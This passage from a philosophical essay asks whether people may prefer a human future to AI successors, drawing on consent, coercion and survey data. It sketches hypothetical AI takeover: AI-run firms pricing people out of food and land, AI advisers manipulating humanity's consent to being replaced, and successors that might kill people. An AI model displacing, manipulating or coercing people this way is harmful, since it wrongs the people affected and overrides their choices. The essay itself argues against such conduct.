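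Loyalty to people alive today also has to include caring about what they want. If millions of them hope for human grandchildren, someone loyal to them has some reason to care whether there will be any. This reason is weaker than the reason to save their lives, and it doesn't extend to descendants in a million years, whom few people think about. But it can support a human future for at least a few generations.

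A more self-interested version of the argument is that loyalty is a coalition formed for mutual benefit. On this view, if we include future beings at all, AI systems would be better allies than our distant descendants because they would be more powerful. This seems doubtful, since a bargain usually depends on each side having something to offer, and a being vastly more powerful than we are might have no need to keep its side.

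### Force, displacement and choice

Whether people may prefer a human future is a separate question from what others may do to them. Killing people to make way for better beings wrongs them, whatever they prefer and however much better the beings are. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams like ours. Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to win if they could. He also asks whether we would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

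We obviously wouldn't let aliens kill us because their civilisation was better than ours. But this example can't justify preferring one's own kind, because people under attack are entitled to defend themselves whatever their species. A man may resist a murderer of his own race, and someone who thought the aliens' civilisation better could still defend the people they meant to kill. Alexander himself appeals to rights to life, liberty and property rather than to species. So someone who rejected every argument for preferring humanity would still have to oppose a violent takeover.

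Truthdig claims that accelerationism is compatible with an involuntary and even violent takeover, whereas most pessimists and environmentalists who favour extinction want it to be voluntary. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says we should not resist succession, whatever form it takes, but not of all supporters of fast AI development. Truthdig also quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that the movement does not aim to replace humans with robots, although it suspects such denials are marketing.

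AI could also displace people without attacking them. Suppose that companies run by AI buy farmland at prices no farmer can match. Every seller is happy with the deal, but food becomes so expensive that people who sold nothing go hungry and can no longer afford to have children. The population shrinks and eventually disappears. The people who went hungry never agreed to the sales, so the absence of force doesn't show that humanity chose to be replaced.

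If everyone chose to have artificial children instead of human ones, and could have chosen otherwise, the replacement would not wrong them in this way. The childless generation doesn't wrong its own members either. The choice might still be a mistake, because something valuable could be lost even when nobody has a complaint. Someone who thinks humanity has final value could try to persuade people not to make that choice, but this belief would not entitle anyone to stop them by force.

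### Who could consent for humanity

Consent from everyone would be almost impossible to get. About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen, and we don't think children that young can decide never to have children of their own. Their parents can agree to an operation that a child needs, but not to sterilisation for the sake of a better species. People would have to wait for these children to grow up, and by then more would have been born, unless everyone else had already stopped having children.

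Governments can't easily supply the missing consent. A majority may set everyone's taxes, but most of us think it may not force a minority to die childless. If 99.9% of 8 billion people voted to let AI replace humanity, 8 million would have refused. If the majority respected their refusal, humanity wouldn't end, since 8 million people are easily enough to continue it. A peaceful and fully voluntary replacement is therefore possible only if practically nobody wants to keep having human children.

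Consent also has to be informed and free. Courts are suspicious when an old man leaves his house to a nurse who controlled his letters and visitors, even if he signed the will gladly. Consent to being replaced would be suspect for similar reasons if people had relied for years on AI systems for advice, company and news, particularly if those systems stood to inherit the Earth. People also could not reverse the decision once the last of them was too old to have children.

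Those who refused would be entitled to their lives and property, and to have children. They would probably also need protection from being priced out of food and land. It is less clear that they would be entitled to stop others from creating artificial beings, since a woman who wants human neighbours can't demand that the couple next door have a baby. But they could object to successors that might kill them, just as she could object if the couple were building something that might explode.

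One proposal for sharing the universe would give the nearer part to people who want ordinary human lives and the distant part to those with grander plans. This might satisfy people whose disagreement is about how they themselves should live, but not someone who objects to what happens elsewhere. A person who thinks it monstrous to let animals suffer, for example, would still object if the suffering were on another planet.

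The same difficulty could arise over children. Successors who never aged or fell ill might think that creating an ordinary human child was abuse, and forbid it. But it is hard to call a child a victim if they have a good life and are glad of it. The successors would have a better case for intervening if a community gave its children no chance to leave, or denied them freely available medicine. Even then, they could insist on the medicine and the right to leave without forbidding the births.

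### What surveys can tell us

Vox says most people are definitely not okay with humans dying out and leaving AI behind. This is very likely true, but recent surveys have mostly asked related questions, such as how dangerous AI is and whether it could be conscious.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a *Politico* survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted online by the research firm Public First in September 2026. In the survey, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. 48% favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

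These respondents could have been thinking of a machine that kills people, as in most films on the subject. Someone who fears that might not object to successors who arrive peacefully after humanity chose to end. Others might think AI is completely safe and still hate the idea of being replaced.

An older survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), comes a little closer to the question. It polled American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. People who want to ban sentient AI presumably don't want it to take humanity's place. But some may support the ban to prevent the machines from suffering, rather than out of loyalty to humans.

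*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in fields such as AI, philosophy and forecasting early that year about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, 65% that people will have created them by 2100, and 20% that they will emerge by 2030. The experts disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall. People who think digital minds likely or important may be overrepresented in the sample, according to the report. The forecasts also don't show whether people want a human future, because a person can expect conscious machines without wanting them to take our place.

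*Why They Disagree* (2025) counts arguments that speakers have given about AI risk. Five speakers argued that superintelligent AI would protect humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and four argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space. These numbers are far too small to show how common either view is, but a person can hope for AI as a protector without hoping for it as a successor, or the reverse.

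Researchers surveying attitudes to humanity's replacement would need to describe successors who were conscious and happy, and say whether everyone had agreed to the replacement. They could then ask whether respondents would prefer humans to continue, and separately whether people who refused to be replaced should be free to keep having children. Someone who wanted AI successors might still answer yes to the second question.

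Even a very good survey couldn't show that preferring humans is justified, since large majorities have held racist views in many times and places. But opinion has some moral weight here, because reasons of partiality depend on what people are attached to. If almost everyone would be miserable at the prospect of replacement, that is a strong reason not to plan it, whether or not their attachment is rational. Surveys can also show that people have not agreed to something, but they can't show that humanity has agreed, because saying in a poll that you would agree to something is not the same as agreeing to it, and these polls of the public covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people.
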